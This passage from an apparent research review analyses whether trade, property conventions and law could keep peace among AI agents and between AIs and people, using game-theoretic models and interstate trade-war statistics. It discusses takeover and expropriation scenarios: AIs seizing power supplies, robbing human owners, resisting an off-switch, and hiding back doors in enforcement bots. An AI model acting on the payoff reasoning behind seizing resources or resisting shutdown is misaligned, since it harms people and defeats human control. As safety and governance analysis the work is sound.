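The theft is profitable if only the victim stops trading with the thief, but it breaks even once ten partners, or about 1 per cent of the market, stop. If everyone would join the boycott, the theft loses on average even when the others have only a 2 per cent chance of finding out.

But the boycotters must be willing to take part. Each gives up trade worth 10 to punish a theft that did it no harm. It loses little if another agent sells the same service. So although competition lets a thief replace its victim, it also lets the boycotters replace the thief, which makes replaceable partners less of a problem for the peace than they first appear. A thief is more dangerous when nobody else sells its service, because its customers would lose too much by boycotting it.

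Filan suggested to Salib that reputation could do much of this without courts. Someone had recently stolen Filan's phone in Britain, and going there to pursue the matter would have cost more than the phone. Salib agreed that reputation helps a lot, but said it works best in small groups whose members deal with one another repeatedly. He thinks strangers in a complex economy also need law.

A boycott can't stop a raid by almost the whole market. Suppose 990 of the agents combine to rob the other ten and share the 1,000 that those ten hold. Each attacker gains about 1.01. If trade with each victim is worth 10 to an attacker over all future rounds, the attacker loses 100, far more than it gains. But if the ten are owners who sell very little, so that trade with each is worth only 0.1, the attacker loses 1 and gains slightly more than it loses. If trade is the only protection, the people most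 at risk are those who own a lot and have little to sell.

### Partners that others can replace or copy

An agent that breaks into another agent's computer may leave with a working copy of the program as well as the money. It can then do the victim's job itself, so it loses nothing when their trade ends and no longer has to pay for the work. Human thieves can rarely do this, and a pirate who kills a navigator loses the navigator's skill. In the example with a thousand agents, a thief that copied its victim would gain 100 and lose nothing unless others punished it.

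The humans in Salib and Goldstein's game have the same option. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company will want to replace an AI that shares 40 per cent of its goals with one that shares 80 per cent. If the new AI has the same abilities, people can shut down the old one and keep receiving cures. The model assumes that an attack ends the trade, but here people would only change suppliers. The prospect of losing trade therefore protects an AI only to the extent that nobody can build a substitute for it. On the AIs' side, Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs a right to reproduce, because an AI that could easily coordinate with many copies of itself might no longer have enough reason to cooperate with people.

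People may also become replaceable if AIs eventually do every job better. Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs could still gain by buying from people because of comparative advantage, the principle that a job should go to whoever gives up least by doing it, even if someone else could do it faster. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, which would cost her $500 in lost fees. Betty, an accountant, needs a full hour but charges only $300, so Alice saves $200 by hiring Betty even though Alice is faster.

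An AI can copy itself, so it may never be short of time as Alice is, but it may be short of computer chips. If each hour on a chip is valuable, the AI does better to pay people to look after its servers than to use chip time controlling robots. People don't need advanced chips to live, so employing them uses up little of this scarce resource. This argument does not get weaker as AIs improve, because a more capable AI loses more by wasting an hour of chip time.

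The argument fails when both sides need the same scarce input. Suppose energy is scarce, a robot uses 2 kilowatt-hours to repair a server, and a person needs 5 kilowatt-hours of food, heat and light to do the same job. Any wage the person could live on would take more energy than using the robot, so the AI has no reason to hire the person. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI in this position would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They hope that a very capable AI would end the shortage instead, perhaps by helping to build fusion reactors. That might work for energy, but land, which people also need, could become scarce next.

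Even where comparative advantage holds, it shows only that trading is better than leaving each other alone. Alice's $200 is a reason to hire Betty, but it would not stop an unscrupulous Alice from robbing her if Betty kept $10,000 at home and Alice expected to get away with it. Trade protects people from AIs only if the AIs' gains from it are large compared with what people own, and at first people would own almost everything.

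### Bargaining in the shadow of war

In the models so far, each side could only attack or keep the peace. Rivals can also make a deal in which one gives something up. Fearon asks why they would ever fight instead of making such a deal. In his example, two sides dispute $100. They can agree on a split, or they can fight, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. A side that fights wins $50 on average and loses $20 in costs, which leaves $30. Both should therefore prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

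More generally, let p be the chance that side A wins, and let a and b be the costs of war to sides A and B, as shares of the prize. Both sides would rather accept any deal that gives A a share between p − a and p + b than fight. Such deals exist whenever war costs something, as long as the sides can divide the prize and don't enjoy gambling for its own sake.

Trade widens the range of such deals. If war would also cost each side $10 in lost trade, each would accept as little as $20, and the range would grow from $40 to $60. But both sides already preferred some deal to war, so a wider range keeps the peace only if it helps them overcome whatever was stopping them from agreeing. Fearon thinks the most important obstacles are private information and commitment problems.

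Private information can make both sides too confident. If each is sure that it would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 satisfies both. Lost trade would have to cost each side $30 before they could agree, and then only on an even split. They could compare what they know, but each has a reason to bluff, and telling the truth can reduce a side's chance of winning. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. If Japan had explained how it planned to win, it would have made victory less likely.

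Fearon illustrates a commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate. The victim in Salib and Goldstein's game can't retaliate either. The attacker holds back only because it would lose the victim's trade, so their argument is much weaker if the attacker has a substitute for the victim.

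Enough trade can solve some commitment problems. Suppose two sides are dividing $100, and whichever strikes first wins all of it three times in four. After the costs of fighting, striking first is worth $55, and the two sides cannot both get $55 out of $100. If war would also cost each side $10 in lost trade, each needs only $45 to stay peaceful, so an even split of $50 each is stable.

Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down. Suppose people and AIs have $100 to divide this year and another $100 next year. War costs each side $20, and the winner takes everything from then on. People would have a 70 per cent chance of winning this year but only a 10 per cent chance next year. Fighting now is worth $120 to people (70 per cent of $200, less the $20 cost). If they wait, the AIs can give them at most the full $100 this year, and next year people will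 be too weak to demand anything. The AIs would be willing to promise them $30 next year to avoid a war now, but nothing would make the AIs keep that promise.

Trade worth more than $10 a year to people would make waiting the better choice, if the AIs still wanted to trade in the second year. Salib and Goldstein argue that rights which create gains for both sides avoid this trap. In this example, people avoid it only if the gains are large enough and at least some of them continue after the shift in power. An AI that has become much stronger may also have found substitutes for human work.

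### Breaking off trade to send a message

Some political scientists doubt that the fear of losing trade does much to prevent war. In *Investing in the Peace*, Gartzke, Li and Boehmer argue that the usual account of how economic ties restrain conflict is implausible, because if everyone knows a war would hurt one side more, its rival can demand more. They say trade helps mainly by letting states show they are serious without using violence. James Morrow, another political scientist, has made a similar argument.

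Suppose one state threatens to stop trading with another unless the other gives up its claim to a port. Stopping trade would cost the first state $20, which is worth it if the state values the port at $50 but not if it values the port at $10. So if the first state does stop trading, the other learns without any fighting that the first state is serious.

But lost trade can also reduce the risk of war without any signal. Suppose A makes a final demand for part of $100, and B either accepts or fights. Each side has an even chance of winning the full $100 in a war. War costs A $20, and it costs B anything from nothing to $40, with every amount equally likely. Only B knows its own cost. If A demands 50 + k dollars, B refuses whenever its cost is below k, which happens with probability k/40. A's average payoff is then 50 + k/2 − k²/40, which is highest when k is 10. A therefore demands $60, and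 B fights one time in four.

Now suppose war would also cost B $10 in lost trade. A's best demand rises to $65, but B fights only one time in eight. If war would cost A $10 in trade as well, A demands $60 and B never fights. A does exploit B's dependence on trade, as the sceptics expect, but the risk of war still falls, and it falls furthest when both sides depend on the trade.

Such signals would be weaker among many small agents. An agent with ten other suppliers loses almost nothing by breaking off trade with one of them, so doing it is little evidence of how willing the agent is to escalate.

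### The causes of war, applied to AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Salib's co-author Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a conflict between people and human-level AI, and expects the usual obstacles to a deal to be unusually severe. The two sides may disagree about who would win because AI abilities are hard to measure, and a score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into odds of winning a war. There would be no earlier wars between people and AIs to learn from. Some weapons that work on people, such as biological ones, might be useless against AIs. People may also refuse to believe that systems they regard as tools could fight, and so see no reason to bargain.

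Goldstein also expects large shifts in power. AIs improve as developers add data and computing power, they sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and they can help to build better AIs. Some disputes would be hard to settle because they are about power itself. Accepting an off-switch would weaken the AIs in every later dispute, and being allowed to improve themselves would strengthen them. A war might also be hard to limit. Two countries can agree to spare each other's cities, but AIs may have no cities or civilians to spare.

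Trade plays only a small part in Goldstein's analysis. He notes that a rising power with a productive trading relationship may have less reason to demand new terms. That could make AIs less greedy, but people in the two-year example would attack out of fear of what AIs might demand later. To hold off, they would need some reason to believe that the AIs will stay content. Goldstein puts more weight on measuring AI abilities better, capping their growth, making AI systems more similar to people and letting them take part in democratic politics.

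Some of these dangers should be smaller between AI agents. Two agents that run the same model can probably judge each other's abilities fairly well, and they think at similar speeds. If one agent in a thousand gets an upgrade, the others can still defeat it together. But four hundred of the thousand may run the same developer's model. If the developer announces a much better version for next month, the other six hundred have a reason to attack this month, unless they expect to gain more from trading with the improved agents than they fear losing to them.

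## Models of property: shared convention and open theft

Trade gives little protection to owners who have nothing to sell, and people may one day be such owners. Guive Assadi, the blogger guive whose comparison with Alaska came up earlier, considers this case in his essay *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. He lists two differences between his argument and that of Salib and Goldstein. His argument doesn't depend on their assumption that AIs will want to buy human labour. They also treat the goals of AIs as fixed, while he thinks property rights would give developers a reason to build AIs with better goals.

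The second point depends on wages. An AI with a right to its wages could keep them, so a developer could recover its costs only by building an AI that wanted to hand some of them over. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an episode of his podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan objected that a developer who can make an AI give away its wages can presumably make it do anything else, so people wouldn't need the protection of property rights. Assadi agreed that this might be true of the first AIs. But he expects values to drift as developers build and copy later generations, and he wants a system in place that still protects people when that happens. He accepts that if alignment turns out to be hard, his proposal would work as a pause on AI, because few developers would pay to build AIs that keep everything they earn.

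### Why an intruder backs down

Biologists have a simple model of how property can exist without law. Two animals want the same patch of ground, and each can fight or back down. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) studied such contests by looking for an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no other strategy can beat once the whole population has adopted it. They thought most real contests were asymmetric, for instance because one animal is bigger. In the Hawk-Dove-Bourgeois game, the only asymmetry is that one animal already holds the ground. A Hawk always fights. A Dove never fights, and shares with anyone else who won't. A Bourgeois fights for what it holds but leaves other owners alone.

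The same arithmetic applies to software agents that copy whichever strategy earns most. Suppose the prize is worth 10 points, the loser of a fight loses 20, the two sides are equally strong, and every agent is the owner in half of its encounters. Each side then averages (10 − 20)/2, or −5, from a fight. In a population of Bourgeois agents, each gets 10 as an owner and nothing as an intruder, for an average of 5. A Hawk that joins them also gets 10 as an owner, but it averages −5 as an intruder because owners fight back, so its overall average is only 2.5. A population of Hawks and Doves with no idea of ownership would also end up averaging 2.5, so the convention doubles what the agents earn.

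If the loser of a fight loses only 5, each side averages 2.5 per fight, and the invading Hawk averages 6.25 against the owners' 5, so more agents become Hawks and the convention collapses. In general, the convention survives only if the harm from losing a fight is greater than the value of the prize.

This is encouraging for property among equals, but much less so for people. If fights do a lot of harm, the rule "AIs respect one another's property, and people give way to any AI" is just as stable as the ordinary rule. A person would do better to give way and get nothing than to resist and average −5. The model shows why agents might stick to a rule about property, but not which rule it will be.

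The model also assumes that the two sides are evenly matched. If the winner of a fight gains 10 and the loser loses 20, an attacker that wins more than two-thirds of its fights gains on average even if the owner always fights back. A weak owner therefore needs help from others unless the attacker has some other reason not to attack.

### Backups and copies

For an animal, the cost of 20 might be a broken leg. An agent with a backup loses only the work done since its last save and any hardware destroyed in the fight. If backups cut the cost from 20 to 5, the convention in the example would collapse. But an agent could not use a backup to recover a confiscated machine or a fine, so a court could raise the cost again by imposing these penalties.

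*Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2026), a survey of the economics of conflict, includes a model that raises a similar worry. Suppose two unarmed parties could split a disputed $100 equally, but if one secretly buys a cheap weapon, it is sure to win a fight. If the fight would destroy $60, the armed party would get only $40 and would do better to accept its $50 share. If the fight would destroy only $20, the armed party would get $80 by fighting, so unarmed peace breaks down.

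The parties can still keep an armed peace, in which each side's share depends partly on its weapons. In this model, they must spend at least a combined $10 on arms if a fight would destroy $20, and at least $20 if it would destroy $10. Backups might therefore leave an economy of agents peaceful but heavily armed.

AIs have more to gain from theft because they can copy themselves. Filan pointed out on AXRP that an AI that captured a data centre could fill it with copies of itself, which the other states couldn't do if they conquered Alaska. Assadi replied that computers are much easier to break than land, so weak AIs that expected to lose their data centre could blow it up and leave nothing to steal. Filan thought that owners would make valuable computers harder to break, and the two agreed that the question was open. Backups would help the defenders, because an agent with a copy elsewhere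 could destroy its own data centre and survive, a threat that people can't make about the farmland they live on.

### When nobody enforces anything

If agents stopped respecting ownership, each would have to decide how much to spend on taking and guarding things. Economists model such fights with a contest function, which converts each side's spending into its chance of winning. In the simplest version, an agent's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, so an agent that spends $30 against a rival's $10 wins three times in four.

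Suppose n equal rivals compete for a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. If one rival spends x and the others spend X between them, its expected profit is Vx/(x + X) − x. It keeps spending until one more dollar would raise its expected winnings by only a dollar, which happens when VX/(x + X)² = 1. Equal rivals spend the same amount, so X = (n − 1)x, and therefore x = V(n − 1)/n². Together they spend (n − 1)/n of the prize's value, which is half for two rivals and 90 per cent for ten. With a prize of $100, each of ten rivals spends $9 for a one in ten chance of winning and makes an average profit of $1.

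By this formula, a thousand agents after the same prize would spend 99.9 per cent of its value on the contest, which counts against the idea that small agents will be peaceful because they are small. But the formula gives a worst case, because all the rivals want the same thing and none of it is secure. If 90 per cent of the wealth were secure, two equal rivals would spend 5 per cent of the total on fighting instead of 50. States have no court that can reliably coerce them, yet they spent only about 2.3 per cent of world output on their armed forces in 2023, according to Skaperdas and Vaidya, and much of that paid for weapons that nobody fired.

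The economist Hirshleifer (1995) asked in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* when a system like this can last. He used "anarchy" to mean a system where no higher authority controls how participants take and guard resources. He regarded it as a fragile kind of order that needs two conditions to survive.

Extra effort in fighting must bring strongly diminishing returns. Contest models represent this by raising each side's effort to a power, m, which measures how decisive a lead in effort is. An agent that puts in twice as much effort as its rival wins 59 per cent of the time if m is 0.5, 67 per cent if m is 1 and 89 per cent if m is 3. When m is high, the winner of one fight can use its gains to win the next, so a small lead soon becomes a large one. Attacks on computers could be very decisive, because a flaw in one agent's software may also expose every other agent that runs the same software.

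Incomes must also stay above what the participants need to survive. In the contest for $100, ten rivals keep $1 each. If each needs $2 to pay for its hardware, rivals will fail until only seven are left, and if each needs $10, only three will survive. Hanson's ems, whose wages barely cover the cost of running them, could hardly afford such a contest. An economy that began with many small agents might then end up with a few large ones.

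Hirshleifer thought that a failed anarchy could turn into a hierarchy or into "amorphy", his term for a state with no form. Fish in the open sea live like this, eating what they find and defending nothing. AI agents might likewise use whatever processor time they could find and move on before anyone stopped them.

### Trade in things that thieves can take

When property is insecure, trade can also give people a reason to fight. Skaperdas and Vaidya show this with a model of a country where land produces oil and workers make either butter or guns. Two groups use the guns to contest the land. Suppose there is one unit of land per worker, the groups contest all of it, and people spend half their income on oil and half on butter. A third of the workers then make guns. This makes butter scarcer, so a unit of oil trades for 0.67 units of butter, compared with 1 if the land were secure.

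Suppose this country opens its borders when the world price of oil is 0.8. If its land were secure, it would import oil, because oil would cost 1 at home. With contested land, it exports oil instead. The higher price makes the land more worth fighting over, so the share of workers making guns rises from a third to two fifths. The country loses more from this extra arming than it gains from trade, and ends up about 4 per cent worse off than with its borders closed. If the world price were below 0.67, opening the borders would make the land less valuable and reduce the fighting.

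In an economy of agents, computer chips could take the place of land. Trade that made chips cheaper would reduce the reward for stealing them, while a boom in demand for AI services would raise it. Trade can therefore increase an attacker's gains as well as its losses, whereas in the models of the previous section it could only increase the losses.

In another model in the survey, two sides contest everything they produce. The more productive side gives up more output for each gun it makes, so it makes fewer guns and ends up with less of the total. Skaperdas and Vaidya give the example of knights and lords, who lived better than the peasants who fed them. By the same reasoning, an obsolete AI with no savings would have little to lose by turning to theft, since nobody would hire it.

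### The fear of being next

Most agents would have reason to avoid all this waste by keeping a working convention. Assadi illustrates the stakes with War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921. The new government nationalised industry without compensation, took farm produce from peasants and eliminated private trade. Lenin reportedly predicted that Russia would be the greatest state in the world within half a year. On AXRP, Assadi said that industrial output fell by 80 per cent, the grain harvest fell by 40 per cent, and Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60 per cent of their people.

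A world war and a civil war did some of that damage, and the essay doesn't say how much. The example also differs from the case that worries Assadi, because Russia depended on the people whose grain and factories the Bolsheviks took. AIs that robbed people who did no work would lose no labor unless the robbery also frightened other AIs.

Assadi thinks open theft from people would frighten other AIs. The example has three kinds of AI, ranging from the fairly capable A's to the highly capable C's. The A's do useful work today, but they can see that newer models will eventually make them obsolete. They will then live on their savings, as people do, so they don't want a rule that anyone useless can be robbed. The C's may have nothing to fear from such a rule. But if they robbed people, the A's and B's might stop working or demand higher pay, because they would no longer trust work to make them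 secure. Filan suggested that the C's could take over the other AIs' machines and run copies of themselves. Assadi replied that small, simple models may always be the cheapest way to do repetitive jobs, in which case the C's would have to build new A's to replace the ones they had destroyed.

The risk needed to deter an AI from robbing people depends on how much people own. Suppose people own a share h of all wealth, and the AIs take it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Every AI's wealth is then multiplied by 1/(1 − h), but the robbery also creates a probability q that any given AI will later lose everything. An AI that wants the highest expected wealth gains from the robbery only if q is less than h. A 2 per cent chance of losing everything is therefore enough to deter it if people own 1 per cent of all wealth, but even a 50 per cent chance is not enough if they own 60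 per cent.

On these assumptions, the AIs' fear of being next protects people least while they own nearly everything and most once they own very little. People would probably still control the police and the power stations while they owned nearly everything. The danger would be greatest if they lost that control while they were still rich. The calculation leaves out the damage theft would do to the wider economy, which would give the AIs another reason not to steal.

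### Who counts as an owner

The three exceptions that Assadi allows, mentioned earlier, correspond to three candidates for a new rule about whose property is safe.

One possibility is that a single superintelligence owns everything. An AI that could do without the rest of the economy would have no reason to care whether others trusted it, and Assadi accepts that property rights would not stop it. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve their own software, at 5 to 10 per cent. Whether one happens depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that r has exceeded 1 in recent years, but he expects it to be lower in an explosion, because there would be no time to build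 more chips or collect much new data from outside.

Another possible model is property rights only for the agents that coordinate best. Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than people, but not perfectly, since they would still have secrets and find it hard to commit themselves to agreements. They might jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce a deal, but one of them could hide a back door in it. He also doubts that better coordinators would rob worse ones. Amazon, for example, is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it leaves him alone. The comparison is less reassuring because the police also protect the ice cream seller.

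People do take what they want from animals. Assadi follows the AI researcher Katja Grace, who argued that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't communicate with them. Ants could clean the insides of pipes if we could explain the job and what we'd give them in return, but AIs will be able to talk to us. On AXRP, Filan raised the harder case of pigs, which don't want to die. Nobody seems to spare them out of worry that killing them would set a bad example for future AIs. Assadi answered that animals don't respect one another's lives either, and that most people have never considered how AIs might one day treat them, while AIs will know that better models are coming.

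The third candidate is property for AIs alone. Assadi points out that most ways of dividing the world into two groups don't lead to war, and he sees no reason why coalitions wouldn't include both people and AIs. He thinks denying AIs rights would make the division more dangerous by giving them a common grievance. Slave revolts, for example, have often ended in the indiscriminate killing of free people.

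Assadi finds only one clear case in which taking everything from a weaker group was in the takers' interest. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost much of its technology. When Europeans arrived around 1800, they found no Tasmanian authority to negotiate with. The settlers killed most of the inhabitants and sent the rest to a penal colony, where they died out. He stresses that the gap in technology was enormous and that the two peoples had never shared a system of property. He expects AIs to spend years working under human property law before they outgrow people, because they will be better than people at some jobs long before they can do all of them.

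The Cherokees are a more troubling case for Assadi's argument. They had treaties with the United States and had adopted modern farming and a form of government similar to its own. Andrew Jackson's administration still took their land and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi calls this irrational because it made other tribes less willing to negotiate, which made later wars more costly. But white Americans went on buying, selling and mortgaging land with no apparent fear of losing it, because everyone understood whom the policy was aimed at.

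A new elite can also take over from old owners without abolishing property. One commenter on *On Owning Galaxies*, an online essay about whether today's wealth will still count after advanced AI, notes that barbarian lords replaced Roman patricians and industrial capitalists replaced aristocrats. Another participant thinks anyone who seized power through AI would need help from existing business and political leaders, who would want to keep money in use. Both could be right, in which case property would survive under different owners.

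### When law would protect the weak

Grace has also considered whether law could protect people from AIs that don't care about them. Hanson hopes it could, which is why he prefers law over values. Grace describes law as an agreement among a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated in a smaller conflict. The weak are then safe, even with no power of their own, as long as those who hold most of the group's power stay committed to the agreement.

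Two of the forces that hold the group together don't depend on human kindness. One is the fear of being next, which Assadi also relies on. The other is the difficulty of winning over a majority without anyone reporting the plot. Suppose a thousand equal agents each have a 1 per cent chance of reporting an invitation to join. A plot that needs 501 of them has less than a 1 per cent chance of staying secret. If ten equal agents hold all the power, a plot needs only six and has a 94 per cent chance of staying secret. Large numbers therefore protect the weak if the agents decide independently, but a thousand copies of one model might all give the same answer.

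Grace acknowledges that empathy and conformity may partly explain why human law is stable. She suggests looking at how societies treat people whom few would mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. She thinks these people are usually better off with law than without it, but says she hasn't studied the question in depth.

Her main worry is an obvious line between two groups. If everyone expects everyone else to side with their own kind, a majority can form without secret meetings. A clear line also weakens the fear of being robbed next, because robbing the other group looks like a special case that nobody will repeat. She therefore thinks people would be safer among many kinds of robots, including mixtures of robot and human, and that separate laws for the two groups would be a terrible idea. Her argument fits the Cherokee case well, and it suggests that the AIs' independence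 from one another matters more to people's safety than how far ahead of people they are.

A majority of voters could take owners' income without a plot. Suppose land earns its owners 5 per cent of its value each year. If AIs could vote, they could pass an annual tax of 5 per cent on the value of land and pay the proceeds to everyone who works. Working AIs that owned land would get much of their money back, while people who lived on rents would lose their whole income. The tax would apply to every owner equally, so an AI that expected to keep working would have little reason to see it as a threat.

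On AXRP, Assadi accepted that some expropriation would probably continue, along with wars and revolutions. He was somewhat concerned by Filan's suggestion that one AI's theft could set off a chain reaction, since the others would have less reason to respect a convention that somebody had already broken. He hoped that AIs would police one another to prevent this. He roughly estimated the risk of human extinction, enslavement or something similar at 5 to 10 per cent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He thought much of the remaining risk came from the possibility that a single AI, or a tightly coordinated group, would quickly outgrow the rest of the economy and no longer need it.

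## Statistics on trade and war between states

Like the agents in some of these models, states trade and have weapons with no court above them. Records of their trade and conflicts go back two centuries, so researchers can check whether states that trade more fight less.

World totals don't settle whether trade prevents war. *Trade in the shadow of war* (Thoenig, 2024) compares world exports, as a share of world output, with the frequency of armed disputes. In the late nineteenth century, trade grew while disputes were common, and the period ended in the First World War. Between the wars, both trade and disputes declined. After 1945, trade rose and disputes became rarer, but disputes did not clearly fall further when trade grew much faster after 1990. Since the 1960s, military spending has fallen as a share of national income while trade has grown. This fits the idea that trade promotes peace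 better, though the end of the Cold War may explain part of the fall in spending.

### Pairs of countries, year by year

Most researchers therefore study pairs of countries. Each row of their data is one pair in one year, such as France and Germany in 1905. The outcome is whether the pair had a militarised dispute, in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against the other. The usual source is the Correlates of War project, an academic database that grades hostility from 1 (no military action) to 5 (a war with at least 1,000 military deaths). Fortifying a border counts as level 3 and a blockade as level 4.

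Conflict is rare in these data. *Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) uses 536,381 rows for the years 1950 to 2000, and only 2,390 of them (0.45 per cent) contain a dispute of level 3 or above. A statistical model estimates how this probability changes with the pair's trade, holding constant other influences such as distance, alliances and democracy.

Researchers usually measure trade between two countries as a share of each country's national income. If two countries with incomes of $1,000 billion and $100 billion trade $10 billion a year, the share is 1 per cent for the larger economy and 10 per cent for the smaller. The political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett use the lower figure, because the state that depends less on the trade is freer to start a conflict.

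In *The Kantian Peace*, Oneal and Russett (1999) applied this method to the years 1885 to 1992 and concluded that trade, democracy and shared membership of international organisations all reduced disputes, as Kant had expected. In *Causes of Peace* (2001), they give effect sizes from their book on the same period. Compared with a typical pair of states, a pair's yearly risk of a dispute is 43 per cent lower if both states depend economically on their trade with each other. It is 33 per cent lower if the less democratic state scores one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) higher on democracy, and 24 per cent lower if the two states share many organisations. All three together lower the risk by 71 per cent.

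### Barbieri's opposite result

In *Economic Interdependence*, Barbieri (1996) found nearly the reverse for 1870 to 1938. Her data had 14,341 rows, with 270 disputes and 14 wars. Low to moderate interdependence was associated with fewer disputes, but extensive interdependence was associated with more. She found no effect on wars.

But fourteen wars are too few to show much. Suppose half of the rows had heavy trade, and heavy trade halved the risk of war. About five of the wars would then fall in the rows with heavy trade and nine in the others. If trade had no effect, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance 42 per cent of the time.

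Much of the disagreement about disputes comes from the choice of measure. Barbieri divides a pair's trade by each country's total trade instead of its national income. The two measures can rank countries in opposite orders, as in this invented example:

| | Trade with neighbour | Total trade | National income | Neighbour's share of trade | Trade with neighbour as share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
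| Closed country | 25 | 50 | 1,000 | 50% | 2.5% |
| Open country | 60 | 600 | 1,000 | 10% | 6% |

The closed country depends more on its neighbour by Barbieri's measure, and the open country depends more by Oneal and Russett's. So if closed economies get into more disputes for any reason, Barbieri's measure will tend to make trade look dangerous. Gartzke and Li (2003), in *Measure for Measure*, tried both measures and found that a high share of total trade went with more disputes, while a high ratio of trade to income went with fewer.

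Barbieri and Peters (2003), in *Measure for Mis-measure*, replied that Gartzke and Li had not used measures compatible with Barbieri's. They agreed that openness, a country's total trade divided by its income, promotes peace, but after controlling for it they still found more conflict between interdependent states. Oneal (2003), in *Measuring Interdependence and Its Pacific Benefits*, rejected share of trade as a measure of interdependence. Hegre (2005), in *Identifying How Trade Matters in Empirical Studies of Interstate Conflict*, thought some of Gartzke and Li's conclusions held only under very restrictive assumptions.

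A test of whether lost trade deters attack works better if it measures trade between two countries as a share of national income rather than of total trade. The closed country in the table would lose at most 2.5 per cent of its income by fighting its neighbour, even though the neighbour accounts for half of its trade. The share of total trade is still somewhat informative, because a country that sells half its exports to one buyer may struggle to find another.

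The result also depends on which pairs of states are included. In *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, Russett and Oneal (1999) first applied their critics' methods to the years 1950 to 1992. They found no link between trade and peace among all pairs, but did find one among pairs that share a border or include a major power, which have most of the disputes. Thousands of other pairs, such as Bolivia and Nepal, hardly trade and never fight, so including them makes low trade appear to go with peace.

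Oneal and Russett had trade figures for only 61 per cent of pairs of states in the period before the Second World War, and some of those were estimates that filled gaps between known years. Leaving out the estimates changed the results little. In *Causes of Peace* they cite an independent check by Scott Bennett and Allan Stam, who found a significant link between interdependence and peace in nine of twelve tests.

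All these tests may still overstate how much evidence there is. If five states fight six others, the data contain 30 pairs at war, although a single decision may have started the war. When *Disputes, democracies, and dependencies* accounts for such links between disputes and for geographical closeness, trade and Kant's other two factors lose most of their statistical power.

### Does peace cause trade?

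A link between trade and peace could also arise because peace encourages trade. Firms avoid places where they expect fighting, and governments restrict sales to likely enemies. Peaceful pairs of states would then trade more even if trade had no effect on war.

Conflict reduces trade. Thoenig cites estimates by Reuven Glick and Alan Taylor for 1870 to 1997, in which trade between warring countries fell by 85 per cent and their trade with neutral countries fell by 12 per cent. Trade took about ten years to recover. Even a quarrel with no risk of war can reduce trade. After France opposed the American plan to invade Iraq, trade between France and the United States fell by about 9 per cent.

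One way to separate cause from effect is to look at which came first. *Causes of Peace*, by Oneal and Russett, found that past trade and past disputes together predicted disputes better than past disputes alone, especially disputes in which soldiers died. But this doesn't show that trade prevents disputes, because merchants who see trouble coming may leave early, making trade fall before the fighting starts. Martin and colleagues found some sign of this. By one method, trade between two countries was below its expected level for three years before a conflict, but the effect disappeared when they used Switzerland instead of the United States as the country of comparison.

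In 2004, Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny estimated two equations together, one for the effect of trade on conflict and one for the effect of conflict on trade. The political scientist Christina Davis quotes their conclusion that "political relations are driving commerce, not the other way around".

The result of this method depends on which variables each equation includes. Neighbours trade more because transport is cheap, and they fight more because they have borders to fight over. If the equation for conflict leaves out distance, the estimate may attribute the neighbours' extra fighting to their extra trade, which can hide any effect of trade in reducing conflict. Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010), in *Trade Does Promote Peace*, re-examined the data from two studies that had found no such effect. They argued that one had left out distance and the other had not allowed properly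 for the countries' size. After correcting both problems, they found that trade reduced conflict and that conflict still reduced trade.

Keshk, Reuveny and Pollins had published further tests earlier that year. According to the publisher's release, *For better trade, give peace a chance* (2010), they modelled proximity in several ways and still found only "weak and inconsistent" signs that trade brings peace. They could get results that supported several rival theories by changing how they treated missing data and defined conflict. The effect of conflict on trade was strong throughout.

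Hegre and colleagues also argue on logical grounds that if violence harms trade, leaders who ignored that harm would be acting irrationally. But this shows only that leaders should give lost trade some weight, and the loss might be too small to change their decision. Thoenig reports Glick and Taylor's estimate that lost trade raised the cost of the Second World War by roughly a third, which did not prevent the war.

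Trade also often continues during a conflict. Russia's share of Ukraine's exports fell from 25.7 per cent in 2012 to 9.9 per cent in 2016, two years after fighting began, but Russia was still Ukraine's largest trading partner. *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies* argues that the more two economies depend on each other, the more reason they have to keep trading during a war. If so, the states that depend most on trade with each other have the least reason to fear that war would end it.

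### Trade with everyone else

Martin and colleagues asked why the growth of world trade had not made conflicts rarer. They use a bargaining model like those described earlier, in which private information sometimes prevents a deal, but does so less often when war would cost the two countries more. The chance that a dispute becomes an armed conflict is

1 − (C/V)²

where V measures how much private information the two sides have and C is the cost of war. For two similar countries,

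C = σλ/(σ − 1) + tb − (λ/(σ − 1) − s)m

Here b is what each country imports from the other, and m is what it imports from everyone else, both as shares of income. War destroys a share λ of each country's productive capacity. It raises the cost of trading with the enemy by a proportion t, and with everyone else by a proportion s. σ measures how easily buyers can replace one country's goods with another's.

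A country loses more from war the more it trades with its rival, and less the more it trades with other countries. If it buys most of its goods from other countries, it suffers less when war damages its own industry and its rival's. This second effect holds only if war does little harm to trade with those other countries, meaning that s is less than λ/(σ − 1).

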